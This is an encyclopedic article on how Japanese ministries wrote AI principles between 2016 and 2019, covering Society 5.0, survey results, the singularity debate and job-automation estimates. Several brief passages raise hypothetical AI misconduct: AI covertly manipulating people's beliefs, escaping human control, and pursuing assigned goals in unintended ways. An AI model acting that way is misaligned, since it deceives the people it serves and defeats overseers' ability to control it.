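# Japanese government AI guidelines and the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, 2016–2019

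## How Japan came to write AI principles

Between 2016 and 2019, the Japanese government published some of the first state-sponsored AI principles. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and the Cabinet Office each convened councils of outside experts to develop them. The main documents are MIC's draft guidelines for AI developers (July 2017), the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (March 2019), which cover society as a whole, and MIC's guidelines for those who provide or use AI services (August 2019). None of them is legally binding.

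*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (Wright, 2023) traces Japan's AI principles to a 2014 dispute over a journal cover. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the professional association of the country's AI researchers, had chosen a drawing of a robot maid that looked like a young woman, holding a broom and a book. Critics called it sexist. Arisa Ema, a member of the society who studies the social side of science and technology, persuaded it to set up an ethics committee. The guidelines the committee issued in 2017 did not mention sexism. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) had already drawn on the committee when it set the agenda for its own AI council in October 2016, and several of the committee's experts joined the council.

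### Councils and the ministries behind them

When a Japanese ministry wants a policy on a new subject, it usually starts by convening a council. The ministry chooses the members, mostly professors and company executives, and its officials serve as the secretariat, preparing background papers, proposing the agenda and bringing drafts for the members to discuss. The council then publishes a report in its own name. The report creates no legal duties, but officials can cite it as the considered view of outside experts.

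MIC's *「インテリジェント化が加速するＩＣＴの未来像に関する研究会」 第５回 議事概要* (2015), the minutes of a study group on the future of information technology, show how such a group typically worked. Eight of its twelve members attended the meeting of 12 June 2015, along with seven people from the ministry. A state minister opened the session, and the head of the ministry's policy research institute presented the draft report. Members also contributed their own material; for example, Shinsuke Shimojo of the California Institute of Technology presented an appendix on whether robots could be conscious. The finished report came out eighteen days after the meeting.

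Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) convened the Conference toward AI Network Society in October 2016. *検討の背景及び今後の検討事項* ("Background and issues for study"), a paper the MIC secretariat prepared for the members in late 2016, contained an outline of the future guidelines, eight draft principles inherited from an earlier council, a list of open questions and three possible layouts. The members could change any of this and did change some of it, but they were editing existing material rather than drafting from scratch.

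MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議及び分科会構成員一覧*, an undated membership list, names 34 members and four advisers of the Conference toward AI Network Society. The list includes the heads of NTT Data, Hitachi, Microsoft Japan and IBM Japan, and professors of law, engineering, economics and education. One member ran a group on technology for older people. Officials from the Cabinet Office and other ministries attended as observers.

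MIC regulates telecommunications. The Cabinet Office coordinates policy across the ministries, including science and technology policy, and has no industry of its own to oversee. In 2016 AI did not clearly belong to either. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) could claim it as an industry, and the education and science ministry could claim it as a field of research. Wright interviewed three members of the councils, one of whom described a "political struggle between three ministries" over who should own AI. According to this interviewee, MIC spoke of an "AI network society", and not simply of AI, because networks are MIC's business. Another interviewee gave the phrase a philosophical origin, but MIC's earlier vocabulary fits the first explanation. The 2015 study group wrote about "intelligent ICT" (information and communications technology), and AI was only one of its six elements,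 which also included faster processors and the spread of the internet.

In practice the two bodies were less separate than their official roles suggest. In May 2016 the cabinet made MIC and the Cabinet Office jointly responsible for promoting discussion of AI principles at home and abroad. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, points out that within the government only MIC and METI have any expertise in AI, and even theirs is limited. The Cabinet Office relies on staff lent for short periods by other ministries, mostly those two. Officials on loan from MIC may therefore have contributed a good deal to Cabinet Office texts on AI.

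### What officials meant by AI

The study group of 2015 worked with a broad idea of AI. In its full report, MIC's *インテリジェント化が加速する ICT の未来像に関する研究会 報告書 2015* (2015), it sorted AI into four categories:

1. Simple control, as in a washing machine that adjusts its cycle to the weight of the laundry.
2. Programs that search a very large number of possibilities, or consult a store of knowledge, under rules that people have set.
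3. Machine learning, in which a program learns from data how much weight to give each factor.
4. Programs that also learn which features of the data matter in the first place.

Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data, belongs in the fourth category. The group called it the breakthrough of fifty years of AI research and cited two results from 2012: a sharp fall in errors at an international image-recognition contest, and a Google system that learned to recognise cats in YouTube images without being told what a cat looks like. The report's chart of AI history came from slides by Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, a member of the group.

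Board games were a familiar measure of progress in AI. The group recalled that in 2012 a program had beaten Kunio Yonenaga, then president of the Japan Shogi Association, at shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. It used shogi and go to illustrate the second category, in which a program looks for moves under fixed rules. That example was out of date less than a year later, when AlphaGo, a system from Google's DeepMind that used deep learning to judge positions and suggest moves, beat the South Korean go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. The match fell between the first meeting of MIC's next council in February and the council's interim report in April.

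Officials used self-driving cars to examine concrete questions of safety and blame. In their late 2016 paper, they considered a "level 3" car, which drives itself but relies on the driver to take over in an emergency. In their scenario, the driver lets go of the wheel and cannot react in time. The officials rated both the probability and the harm as medium, and suggested tests and courses to maintain drivers' skills.

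The singularity, a predicted point at which AI improves itself beyond human intelligence, was further off. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil dated it to 2045, and the study group took that year as its horizon. According to MIC's *Report 2015* (2015), the English summary, most members expected AI to surpass people in some respects by then without matching human intelligence as a whole, and they discussed whether it might go further in the longer run.

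### Why guidelines and not a law

The 2017 draft for developers describes itself as "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law", meaning published rules or guidance that carry no legal obligation. It states that it is "NOT appropriate" (capitals in the original) to treat the text as aimed at introducing regulation.

A government might prefer guidelines to legislation because it can revise them without going back to parliament, which is useful when it is hard to predict what the technology will look like in five years. It can also offer them to other countries without negotiating a treaty, which mattered to MIC from the start. Its officials took as their models the privacy and security guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries whose recommendations do not bind members but are often incorporated into national law. The secretariat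 noted that the OECD's privacy guidelines took about two and a half years, from early 1978 to September 1980, and its cryptography guidelines took thirteen months.

Vagueness also helped the experts agree. One of Wright's interviewees recalled that some computer scientists thought people would not be able to control AI in the future, while legal scholars insisted that they must. Both sides could accept abstract, non-binding wording. This reason is less flattering than flexibility but probably important, because a binding duty to keep AI controllable would have forced the group to settle whether anyone could comply with it.

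Ichikawa adds that precautionary rules are hard to enact in the Japanese legal system and would slow innovation. Ichikawa's main explanation, however, is cultural: the Japanese public does not share Western anxiety about a future AI with general, human-level abilities. This explanation seems unnecessary for the first documents, since British legislators were just as reluctant to regulate. MIC's officials noted at the time that a House of Commons committee had concluded in autumn 2016 that it was too soon to regulate AI across the board.

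Ichikawa describes the limits of this approach. Guidelines mainly help large companies avoid unintended harm. They often fail to reach small and medium-sized firms, and malicious actors ignore them. They may work in Japan because most businesses there tend to follow the government's published norms anyway.

The councils approached their subject through ELSI, the study of a technology's ethical, legal and social implications. The approach comes from the Human Genome Project in the United States, which began an ELSI programme in 1990. It first appeared in a Japanese government policy document in 2004. Wright, following earlier work by Mikami and colleagues, objects that in Japan ELSI has made ethics an add-on that experts attend to after the engineers have decided what to build. The government's science and technology plan of January 2016 gives this objection some support, since it called for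 ethical guidelines "as and when necessary" in response to advances in research.

### The sequence, 2015–2019

The dates below come mainly from MIC's secretariat paper and from the introduction to MIC's *Report 2021* (2021).

| Date | Body or document |
|---|---|
| February 2015 | MIC's policy research institute sets up a study group on the future of information technology, chaired by Jun Murai of Keio University |
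| 30 June 2015 | The study group publishes *Report 2015* |
| 22 January 2016 | The cabinet adopts the Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan, which introduces Society 5.0, the government's vision of a society that joins digital and physical space |
| 2 February 2016 | MIC's AI Networking Review Conference, with 37 members, meets for the first time |
| April 2016 | Prime Minister Shinzo Abe establishes the AI Technology Strategy Council |
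| 15 April 2016 | The Review Conference publishes its interim report, with eight draft principles for AI development |
| 29–30 April 2016 | MIC's minister, Sanae Takaichi, hands out the eight principles at a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu |
| May 2016 | The Cabinet Office's Advisory Board on AI and Human Society begins work |
| 20 June 2016 | The Review Conference publishes *Report 2016*, on the impact and risks of networked AI |
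| October 2016 | MIC convenes the Conference toward AI Network Society |
| March 2017 | The Advisory Board publishes its report |
| 28 July 2017 | The Conference publishes the draft guidelines for AI developers (2017 Draft Guidelines) |
| 2018 | The Cabinet Office sets up the Council for Social Principles of Human-Centric AI |
| July 2018 | The Conference publishes draft principles for the use of AI |
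| 29 March 2019 | The government adopts the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI |
| 9 August 2019 | The Conference publishes the final guidelines for the use of AI (Utilization Guidelines) |

### The same people in different rooms

Fewer people were involved than the number of bodies in the table suggests. Osamu Sudoh, a professor of information studies at the University of Tokyo, chaired the Review Conference of 2016 and then the Conference toward AI Network Society. The Cabinet Office's *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議」議長、副議長及び構成員について* (2023) also lists him as chair of the Social Principles council. That list dates from four years after the council finished the principles, so on its own it is weak evidence of who wrote them, but Wright confirms that the council shared members with MIC's conference from the start.

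Susumu Hirano of Chuo University came to AI from related subjects. According to Yoshida (2016), in *IoTの衝撃と総務省の取組*, Hirano chaired a MIC panel in 2015 that discussed drones, robots and self-driving cars. The next year Hirano was deputy chair of the Review Conference, and then led the subcommittee on development principles in its successor, the group most closely connected with the 2017 Draft Guidelines. Ema, who had started the ethics committee at the AI society, was a member of the Review Conference and then of both its successor's subcommittees, but not of the successor's main conference. Both are on the Cabinet Office's 2023 list.

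Of the four, only Matsuo belonged to the original study group of 2015. Matsuo then sat on both of MIC's later conferences and went on to chair the AI Strategy Council, which the Cabinet Office set up in 2023 (Cabinet Office, *AI戦略会議 構成員名簿*). Ema is also a member of the council.

The overlap extends beyond these four. At least seven people on the Social Principles council's 2023 list had also served on MIC's conference or its subcommittees. One of them, Toshio Iwamoto of NTT Data, had also been in the 2015 study group.

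The texts resemble each other, as might be expected from such a small circle. Wright describes the Social Principles as essentially a consolidation of MIC's two sets of guidelines, although the second set was still a draft when the Social Principles came out and was not finalized until more than four months later. Shared membership probably explains only part of the resemblance. Wright's interviewees say that both councils compared and combined existing foreign principles, and that the people who worked on MIC's texts drew on lists from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and the Future of Life Institute, both based in the United States. Different people comparing the same lists might have produced similar principles.

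The circle was also narrow in another respect. By Ema's count, women made up 13.8 percent of the members who created the Social Principles.

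## Society 5.0, the vision the principles were meant to serve

Japan's cabinet decided what AI was for before the councils wrote the country's AI principles. On 22 January 2016, it adopted the Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan and with it the vision of Society 5.0. Three years later, the Social Principles took Society 5.0 as the goal and AI as a means of reaching it.

A 1995 law requires the government to publish a science and technology plan every five years. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, made up of ministers and appointed experts, prepares the plan. The prime minister chairs the council, and the Cabinet Office staffs it. Carraz and Harayama's *Japan's Innovation Systems at the Crossroads* describes the plans as broad statements of direction rather than detailed lists of research priorities. Yuko Harayama was an executive member of the council, so the article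 is partly an insider's defence.

### The fifth society

Society 5.0 is so named because it would follow four earlier kinds of society: hunting and gathering, farming, industrial, and information. Innovation in science and technology would create this fifth kind. The Government of Japan's *The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2016) describes this sequence only in a footnote. Its main text more often uses the term "super smart society", and uses "Society 5.0" sometimes for that society and sometimes for the programme of work leading to it.

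In a super smart society, people would receive the goods and services they need "at the required time and in just the right amount". Everyone would have access to high-quality services, whatever their age, gender, region or language. The planners expected robots and AI to work alongside people, adapt services to each user and anticipate needs. They wanted anyone to be able to provide services as well as receive them.

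Later official texts define Society 5.0 differently, as a "human-centered society" that reconciles economic development with solving social problems by closely integrating digital and physical space. The Cabinet Office's web page *Society 5.0* credits this wording to the Fifth Plan, but the plan's own definition does not contain it. That 2016 definition is about how well services reach their users, and a provider could meet it without giving those users any say. Official emphasis shifted to "human-centered" soon afterwards, and the Cabinet Office eventually used a similar term, "Human-Centric", in the title of the Social Principles.

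### From sensor to service

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and turns the heating on or off. Asia Times describes Society 5.0 as this kind of feedback loop on the scale of a whole society. The education and science ministry gives the official version in MEXT's *Society 5.0 Envisioned on the Frontispiece* (2023). In outline, it works like this:

1. Sensors and connected devices collect data in physical space, for example on traffic, the weather or people's movements.
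2. Networks carry the data to computers, which store it in digital space.
3. AI analyses the data, runs simulations, and makes predictions and decisions.
4. The results return to physical space as advice, a service or a machine's action, and the sensors record what happens next.

Suppose an older person with a heart condition lives in a mountain village with no doctor and few buses. A wrist sensor records the person's pulse and movements. An AI system finds an irregular pattern in the readings and makes a diagnosis, and a doctor in a distant city provides treatment online or through a robot. The Cabinet Office's 2021 *Society 5.0 認知度調査* ("Society 5.0 awareness survey") describes future medicine in similar terms. If the patient has to go to hospital, a driverless taxi could take them there. Raconteur describes driverless buses and taxis as the government's answer to poor public transport in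 rural areas, where they would give residents cheap access to cities and jobs.

The planners of Society 5.0 wanted to connect services that could also exist separately, such as remote medicine and driverless taxis. The medical system could then call a taxi that already had data on snow and road closures. This required common data formats and shared security technology, so the plan called for a common platform, which would also offer public data such as three-dimensional maps, satellite positioning and weather records. The planners conceded that nobody could connect every system at once, and worked from a list of eleven, with transport, energy and manufacturing at the core. Community care for older people was on the list but would join later.

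Each step in the village example can fail. In its review of the Fifth Plan, the Cabinet Office listed some fears the public might have: an AI system makes a wrong diagnosis, a surgical robot malfunctions, or a self-driving bus breaks down and causes an accident. The plan itself warned that cyberattacks would do more physical damage once digital and physical systems were so closely joined, and called for security to be built in from the design stage. But neither the plan's definition nor the ministry's outline settles which decisions an AI system may make alone and which belong to the doctor or the patient, a question that fell to the AI councils.

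### Why government and business wanted it

Japan had an ageing population and a low birth rate. According to the plan, the rising cost of social security and the decay of infrastructure had become a major constraint on the economy, and rural communities were in decline. Carraz and Harayama add labour shortages and weak prospects for growth. Automation was an obvious remedy for the lack of workers. Raconteur gives the example of sensors and robots that would inspect roads, bridges, tunnels and dams because the construction industry cannot find enough people.

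The planners were also watching rival programmes abroad that concentrated on manufacturing: Made in China 2025, Industry 4.0 in Germany and, in the United States, the Advanced Manufacturing Partnership. Japan's planners extended the idea to health care, transport, finance and public services, and set out to build "the world's first super smart society". They wanted the common platform to have distinctively Japanese features, backed by patents and international standards, to give Japanese industry an advantage. MEXT's *Challenges in Realizing a Super Smart Society* (2017), the English edition of the ministry's 2016 white paper, presents Japan as a "global frontrunner" whose solutions could later serve other countries. In June 2017 the cabinet approved a growth strategy that described Society 5.0 as the way out of long-term stagnation.

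Keidanren, the country's most important business federation, did much to spread the term. It endorsed Society 5.0 in April 2016, less than three months after the cabinet adopted the plan, and published an action plan in February 2017. Keidanren's *Revitalizing Japan by Realizing Society 5.0* distinguishes Society 5.0 from the information society by scale, saying that computers had so far improved individual activities and that the next step was "optimizing society as a whole". In a 2018 booklet, Keidanren put the vision in an international context by presenting it alongside the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). Hitachi, NEC, Fujitsu, Toyota and Panasonic used the term in their corporate strategies.

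JEITA, the electronics industry's main association, argued in its recommendations in *Toward Social Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Realize SDGs and Society 5.0* (2018) that AI "exists for the sake of society so therefore it should be actively used". It started from the view that more AI would be good for an ageing country, but it accepted duties that continue after a sale, such as improving safety during use and recording unnatural behaviour by AI products. It also asked for a legal safety net.

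Support was thinner outside the large companies. Government reviewers searched companies' securities reports for related terms and found growing interest after 2016, but the Cabinet Office estimated that only about 50 companies showed any interest in the vision itself rather than its technologies. About a fifth of national research agencies showed a clear awareness of the vision, though their annual plans might have been expected to follow government policy.

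### From technology-driven to human-centred

Harayama (2016) presented Society 5.0 to a UK–Japan meeting on 29 November 2016, in slides titled *Artificial Intelligence and Society*. Harayama summed up the change in policy as a move from "technology-driven" to "human-centered" and took a lesson from each earlier society: sustainability from the hunter-gatherers, inclusiveness from the first farmers, efficiency from industry and the "power of intellect" from the information age. The entry for Society 5.0 was blank. The history is loose, since farming also brought landlords and serfs, but Harayama was arguing about what policy should value.

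The change meant organising research funding around problems rather than favoured technologies. In the 1980s, the government had tried to leap ahead of IBM by building a completely new kind of computer in the Fifth Generation Computer Project. Advances in microprocessors made the project's goals obsolete before it finished. Carraz and Harayama use it to show that a government has trouble choosing technologies once its industries have caught up with the leaders. Even so, the Second Basic Plan (2001–2005) still favoured four fields: life sciences, information technology, the environment, and nanotechnology and new materials. The Fourth Plan, which began in 2011, the year of the earthquake and tsunami, was organised around problems instead, and the Fifth Plan continued in that direction.

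In this sense, "human-centred" meant that officials should start from a social problem and then look for the technology. It did not yet mean that people should keep control of machines, although in the slides Harayama also asked whether people could accept AI manipulating their beliefs without their knowledge, and listed "off switches" among the policy challenges. In a 2017 Hitachi interview, *Japan's Science and Technology Policies for Addressing Global Social Challenges*, Harayama argued that digitalization was only a means and that people had to remain the central actors.

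The Fifth Plan retains some of the older approach. It lists technologies to strengthen, including robotics, cybersecurity and big data analysis, and sets a target of 1 percent of GDP for government research spending.

### Old promises and missing measures

Wright's main criticism, in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, is that Society 5.0 continues, or even rebrands, promises that Japanese officials and companies had made about the information society since the end of the 1960s. A 1972 plan by a Japanese computer institute promised a flowering of "intellectual creativity", and supporters of the information society also expected shorter working hours and an end to class divisions. In 1988 the historian Tessa Morris-Suzuki argued that automation was more likely to bring insecure work, a loss of skills and more surveillance, a prediction Wright considers remarkably accurate. A closer predecessor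 of Society 5.0 is Innovation 25, the first Abe government's 2007 vision of life in 2025. New visions with later target dates tend to appear as the old dates approach. For example, the government's Moonshot research programme, launched in 2019, aims to free people from the limits of "body, brain, space, and time" by 2050.

The resemblance is clear, but a repeated promise can still come true. Cheap sensors and machine learning now make some services feasible that were not in 1972. Still, the history justifies asking for evidence that the promised services are being delivered.

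Wright also accuses the government of technological determinism, the belief that new technology drives social change and society can only adapt. The number in "Society 5.0" encourages this reading because it presents history as a series of numbered versions. So does the later idea of an "AI-Ready Society", which has to change its institutions before it can benefit from AI. A sentence in the 2016 white paper also fits the criticism: "Japan cannot go against the tide of the times." The next sentence, however, states that technological innovation alone is not enough.

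Supporters say that people can choose the direction of change even if they cannot choose whether it happens. The World Economic Forum's *Modern society has reached its limits. Society 5.0 will liberate us* (2019) makes this case. It acknowledges that digital technology may eliminate jobs and widen inequality, and concludes that people should decide what society they want instead of trying to predict it. Carraz and Harayama likewise admit that innovation can do harm, and describe Society 5.0 as an invitation to all citizens to help shape the future. This answers the crudest form of the charge, but it does not fully answer Wright, because citizens who may choose only how to digitalize have lost the more basic choice of whether to digitalize a given part of life.

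The lack of a test for success is the more serious weakness. The 2016 definition does not specify how well services must match needs, or for how many people, before Japan qualifies as a super smart society. The plan left its key indicators "to be determined separately". It set numerical targets only where officials thought they could quantify a result, and its spending target measures effort rather than outcome. The planners did promise "social measurement functions" to show the effects and social costs of the new systems, which would have helped.

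Carraz and Harayama treat the vagueness as deliberate. The council expected technology to change in unforeseeable ways, so it wanted to prepare the country for surprises instead of fixing a design. In their view, Society 5.0 still had to be "nurtured, tested and developed" before it could become an operational concept, and a tight definition would have shut out ideas from below. This is a reasonable way to begin a programme, but it becomes harder to defend after ten years, when taxpayers might want to know whether it worked.

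### A new definition in 2021

The Sixth Plan, which the cabinet adopted on 26 March 2021, kept the name Society 5.0 but redefined it as a society that is sustainable and resilient against threats, keeps people safe and enables each person to achieve well-being. The education and science ministry attributed the change to COVID-19, natural disasters, global warming and people's growing interest in things other than wealth. The Cabinet Office added the more ambitious technical idea that every element of society would have a "digital twin", a working digital model on which planners could redesign a city or a service before changing the real one.

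The government also expanded the human side of the vision. Citizens were to play "a central role in decision-making", and the government called for research that combined the natural sciences with the humanities and social sciences. To achieve the vision, it relied on smart cities, which would test it locally, and on research programmes such as Moonshot. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Science, Technology, and Innovation Basic Plan* mentions spreading smart cities across the country through a public-private platform.

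The new definition is arguably better, since a perfectly timed delivery does little for someone who is unsafe or miserable. But it replaced the old goal before anyone had established how far the country had come towards it, and well-being and resilience are no easier to measure than "just the right amount".

### What the public noticed

The best evidence on delivery comes from the government's own surveys. The share of respondents who had heard of Society 5.0 rose from 12.9 percent in 2019 to 23.6 percent in 2021 among the same age groups. Awareness of the SDGs rose much more over the same two years, from 26.4 to 87.2 percent, according to the Cabinet Office.

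Public awareness of Society 5.0 has grown slowly since. In September 2025 the Cabinet Office surveyed 3,500 people online and found that 27.6 percent had heard of the term, up from 25.9 percent a year earlier. Only about 12 percent knew what it meant, and fewer than 4 percent felt able to explain it to someone else. These figures probably overstate public awareness, because the survey gave every age group equal weight and young people know the term best. In 2021, 41.2 percent of men in their twenties had heard of it, compared with 9.6 percent of women in their sixties.

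A vision can succeed without people knowing its name, so the questions about daily life are more telling. In 2025 about two thirds of respondents felt little or no progress towards Society 5.0, although more than half thought Japan needed it. Results varied a great deal by field:

| Field | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Public administration | 41 percent noticed change in 2025, up from 32 percent in 2021 |
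| Medical treatment | 71 percent noticed little or no change in 2025, against 68 percent in 2021 |
| Personal health management | 70 percent noticed little or no change in both years |
| Disaster response | 71 percent noticed little or no change in 2025, against 70 percent in 2021 |

Online government forms have evidently improved life for some people. But in the fields closest to the village example, which were a large part of the original case for Society 5.0, the public saw almost no change in four years.

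The services people had used fit this pattern. About 55 percent had paid with a QR code or another cashless method and 31 percent had used generative AI, but only 7 percent had seen a doctor online and received medicine or a prescription electronically. About 6 percent had tried a self-driving car or one with advanced driver assistance. Most users found these services beneficial. But cashless payment and generative AI also spread in countries without a Society 5.0 programme, so their popularity is weak evidence that the programme achieved anything.

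Attitudes to AI in these services were mixed but not hostile. Transport was the only one of nine fields in which more people felt worried (35 percent) than hopeful (32 percent). For medical treatment, 34 percent felt hopeful and 23 percent worried. An earlier survey for the review of the Fifth Plan had found more fear than hope about AI in health care. But its question described a robot performing surgery from a distance, which may have alarmed people more than an online consultation would.

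Respondents also ranked the programme's fourteen goals. Safety from disasters came first, with 64 percent calling it important. The integration of digital and physical space, the central mechanism of Society 5.0, came last with 39 percent. The public seems to care much more about the results than about the system meant to produce them.

### The plan in force in 2026

The cabinet adopted the Seventh Plan on 27 March 2026, for the five fiscal years to 2030. JST's *The Cabinet Approved 7th Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan* (2026), from the government's research funding agency, lists its three main pillars as the revival of science, a strategic focus on selected areas of technology, and closer links between science and national security. The government plans to spend 60 trillion yen on research and development over the period. The target for public and private spending combined is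 180 trillion yen, up from 120 trillion under the previous plan. The plan is also the first basic plan to promote research on technology with both civilian and military uses, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Promote R&D for Dual-Use Goods Technology* (2026).

Sanae Takaichi, who as MIC's minister had handed out the first draft AI principles to the G7 in 2016, was by now prime minister. At that day's council meeting, she described the plan as a strategy to make science and innovation "a growth driver" for a stronger and more prosperous country (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Council for Science, Technology and Innovation*, 2026). The OECD notes that the Sixth Plan stressed Society 5.0 as a social vision, while the new plan emphasises basic research, growth and economic security. None of the six pillars the Cabinet Office publicised while the plan was being prepared mentioned Society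 5.0. The new focus on chosen technologies is closer to the 2001 plan than to the human-centred policy Harayama presented in 2016.

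## The singularity and job loss in Japanese public debate

AI was a popular subject in Japan in 2015. SoftBank's talking robot Pepper had sold out within minutes, and bookshops stocked new paperbacks on whether machines would overtake people. The public argued mainly about whether the singularity was coming and how many jobs AI would take. Some experts on the government's councils, notably Yutaka Matsuo, were also prominent in this debate.

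### Those who expected the singularity

The best-known enthusiast was Motoaki Saito, a supercomputer designer who founded the company PEZY Computing. In his 2014 book *エクサスケールの衝撃* ("The exascale shock"), Saito argued that much faster computers would let scientists solve problems in energy, food and medicine so quickly that a "pre-singularity" would arrive well before 2045. He predicted that energy would become practically free, followed by food and clothing, and that people would no longer need to work for a living. The argument is weakest in moving from faster calculation to abundance, because a computer can simulate a new reactor or drug, but someone still has to build and test it. Exascale machines, which perform a billion billion calculations a second, have existed since 2022, but energy has not become free. The optimists lost their most visible advocate when prosecutors arrested Saito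 in December 2017 over fraudulently obtained research subsidies, though the arrest has no bearing on his argument.

Hiroshi Yamakawa, who ran an AI laboratory at the internet company Dwango, had a more specific research programme. In 2015 Yamakawa and colleagues founded the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit group, to build AI with general, human-level abilities. They reasoned that the brain gets its abilities by combining parts such as the neocortex and the hippocampus, so machine-learning programs that imitated each part and were connected in the same way should together be generally intelligent. Researchers could test this hypothesis piece by piece, unlike Saito's forecast, but it depended on neuroscientists knowing enough about the brain's wiring to guide the engineers. The founders also hoped that people would find a machine modelled on the human brain easier to understand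 and live with.

Others expected machines to overtake people but were less enthusiastic about it. The policy institute NIRA interviewed five experts in May and June 2015 for its *人工知能の近未来* (2015) ("The near future of AI"). Masahiko Tsukamoto, a specialist in wearable computers at Kobe University, thought AI was close to overtaking human abilities and might accidentally become malicious. Tsukamoto proposed connecting AI to people through wearable devices, so that it would grow under the control of human brains and people would become cleverer along with it. Osamu Sakura of the University of Tokyo saw no reason to assume that a more intelligent machine would be an enemy, since cars already outran people and calculators already out-calculated them. Sakura worried more about small errors causing large accidents, and about a society that adopted or rejected technology without knowing what it wanted.

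### Noriko Arai and the university entrance exam

Noriko Arai, a mathematician at the National Institute of Informatics, tried to settle by experiment what AI could do. She directed a project called "Can a robot get into the University of Tokyo?", in which researchers built programs to sit the mock exams that Japanese teenagers take before applying to university. Exams are useful for this because millions of people know what a given mark means.

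Japanese cram schools report results as a deviation score, on which 50 is average and 10 points is one standard deviation. By mid-2015 Arai's programs were scoring about 50 in each subject. They did best in subjects that rely on memory, such as history. With a careful choice of subjects, they had an 80 percent chance of admission to 80 percent of Japan's private universities.

Arai concluded that the singularity was not coming. In the NIRA interview, Arai compared deep learning to principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for finding the main patterns in data, and argued that it could never understand meaning. A higher exam score would therefore not lead to machines that made better rational judgments than people.

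The second was that office workers should worry anyway. If a program that understood nothing could match the average school-leaver, many school-leavers were heading for jobs that a program could do. Arai guessed that AI might replace about 30 percent of white-collar jobs, and that the near future would depend on whether the programs' score passed 55 or approached 60. Large companies would have to choose between protecting jobs and staying competitive. Families might stop paying for higher education if it led only to jobs that machines could take.

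In 2016 the programs reached an overall score of 57.1, and the team stopped trying to get them into the University of Tokyo. Arai concluded that more data would not make up for the programs' lack of understanding, and turned to testing how well schoolchildren could read. The project was good evidence about the programs of its day but much weaker evidence about what deep learning could never do, because most of those programs did not use a single large network trained on text, the method that later succeeded.

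### Matsuo's middle position

Matsuo expected a great deal from deep learning and had helped found Yamakawa's initiative, but rejected the idea of the singularity. In the NIRA interview, Matsuo described AI as a subsystem of human society, in which people set a purpose and AI finds a good way to achieve it. Even if AI exceeded the human brain, Matsuo found it hard to imagine AI creating better AI without people, which the singularity depends on.

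This left Matsuo free to treat AI as an economic opportunity. A country with few workers needed AI more than one with many, and Japan had an AI society with about 3,000 members. Matsuo thought Japan could catch up in about two years if it trained a new generation of engineers in deep learning. Masakazu Kobayashi, a technology analyst whom NIRA also interviewed, was less hopeful. He thought Japanese universities and companies had missed the start of deep learning in 2006 and that expensive new institutes might waste public money.

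Matsuo shows that an AI system needs a goal from outside, but the system can still pursue a goal that people gave it in ways they did not intend, so calling it a "tool" describes the intended relationship without guaranteeing that people can control it.

Kumon and Hagi (2016), in *AIをどう見るか* ("How to view AI"), complained that Japan was watching the Western debate instead of joining it. Their data came from 192 contributors to the American website Edge.org, so their complaint about Japan was only an impression. Arai, Matsuo and Yamakawa did take part in the debate, although they addressed much of their work to Japanese readers.

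### How half of all jobs came to be at risk

On 2 December 2015 the Nomura Research Institute (NRI), a large Japanese think tank and consultancy, announced that computers could technically do the jobs of 49 percent of Japan's workers within 10 to 20 years. It had worked with Michael Osborne and Carl Benedikt Frey of the University of Oxford, who had estimated 47 percent for the United States in a 2013 paper. The equivalent figure for Britain was 35 percent.

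Ueda, a consultant at NRI, later explained the method to a labour ministry panel:

1. The researchers took a government-backed survey that described 601 occupations by 30 factors, such as the skills and knowledge each required. At least 30 people in each occupation had answered it.
2. Experts at an Oxford workshop picked out some occupations that computers would certainly take over and some that they certainly would not. NRI replaced a few that did not fit Japanese job definitions.
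3. A machine-learning program worked out which factors best separated the two groups, and kept the ten most useful.
4. The program then gave every one of the 601 occupations a probability of automation.

NRI (野村総合研究所) counted as replaceable everyone in an occupation that scored 66 percent or more. In *日本の労働人口の49％が人工知能やロボット等で代替可能に* (2015) ("49 percent of Japan's workforce replaceable by AI and robots"), it explained that "replaceable" meant a computer could do all of one worker's duties. It left out wages, labour supply and other social conditions, and did not estimate how often a computer might take over part of a job.

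Their list of 100 highly replaceable occupations included general clerks, bank tellers, supermarket staff, train drivers and taxi drivers. The 100 safest included doctors, teachers, bartenders, composers and manga artists. Higher-paid occupations were only slightly safer, with a correlation of −0.16 between an occupation's average wage and its risk.

The program scored 98.9 out of 100 on a standard measure of how accurately it separated the experts' two groups. This score measures only how well the program reproduced the experts' judgments. If they were wrong about which jobs need a human, the program repeated the mistake across hundreds of occupations.

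NRI cautioned against reading too much into the figure, but "half of all jobs" was easier to remember than the conditions attached to it. A spokesperson told Vice that the figure was "only a hypothetical technical calculation". Ueda described it as a maximum and said the purpose was to move the discussion away from the extremes of seeing AI as useless or all-powerful.

### Why rating tasks gives lower numbers

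Six months later, the German economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) published a much lower estimate in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. They found that on average 9 percent of jobs in 21 countries were highly automatable. The figure for the United States was also 9 percent, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47 percent. It was about 7 percent for Japan, 6 for South Korea and 12 for Austria.

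Most of the difference comes from what the researchers rated. If experts judge that computers can do accounts, an occupation-based study of 100 accounts clerks counts all of them as at risk. But one clerk may spend the day entering invoices, while another negotiates with suppliers and trains new staff. A task-based study uses each person's own description of their work and counts only those who do little that is hard to automate, perhaps 10 of the 100. Arntz and colleagues took these descriptions from an international survey of adult skills. They found that even people in occupations judged to be at risk often did work that was hard to automate, especially dealing with others face to face.

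The cut-off widens the gap between the two figures. Both methods count only jobs above a high threshold, which is 70 percent for the German economists. A clerk whose job is 60 percent automatable is not counted, although the clerk's work might change a great deal and the employer might need fewer clerks. The lower figure is the better estimate of how many jobs could disappear entirely, but a poor estimate of how many people AI will affect.

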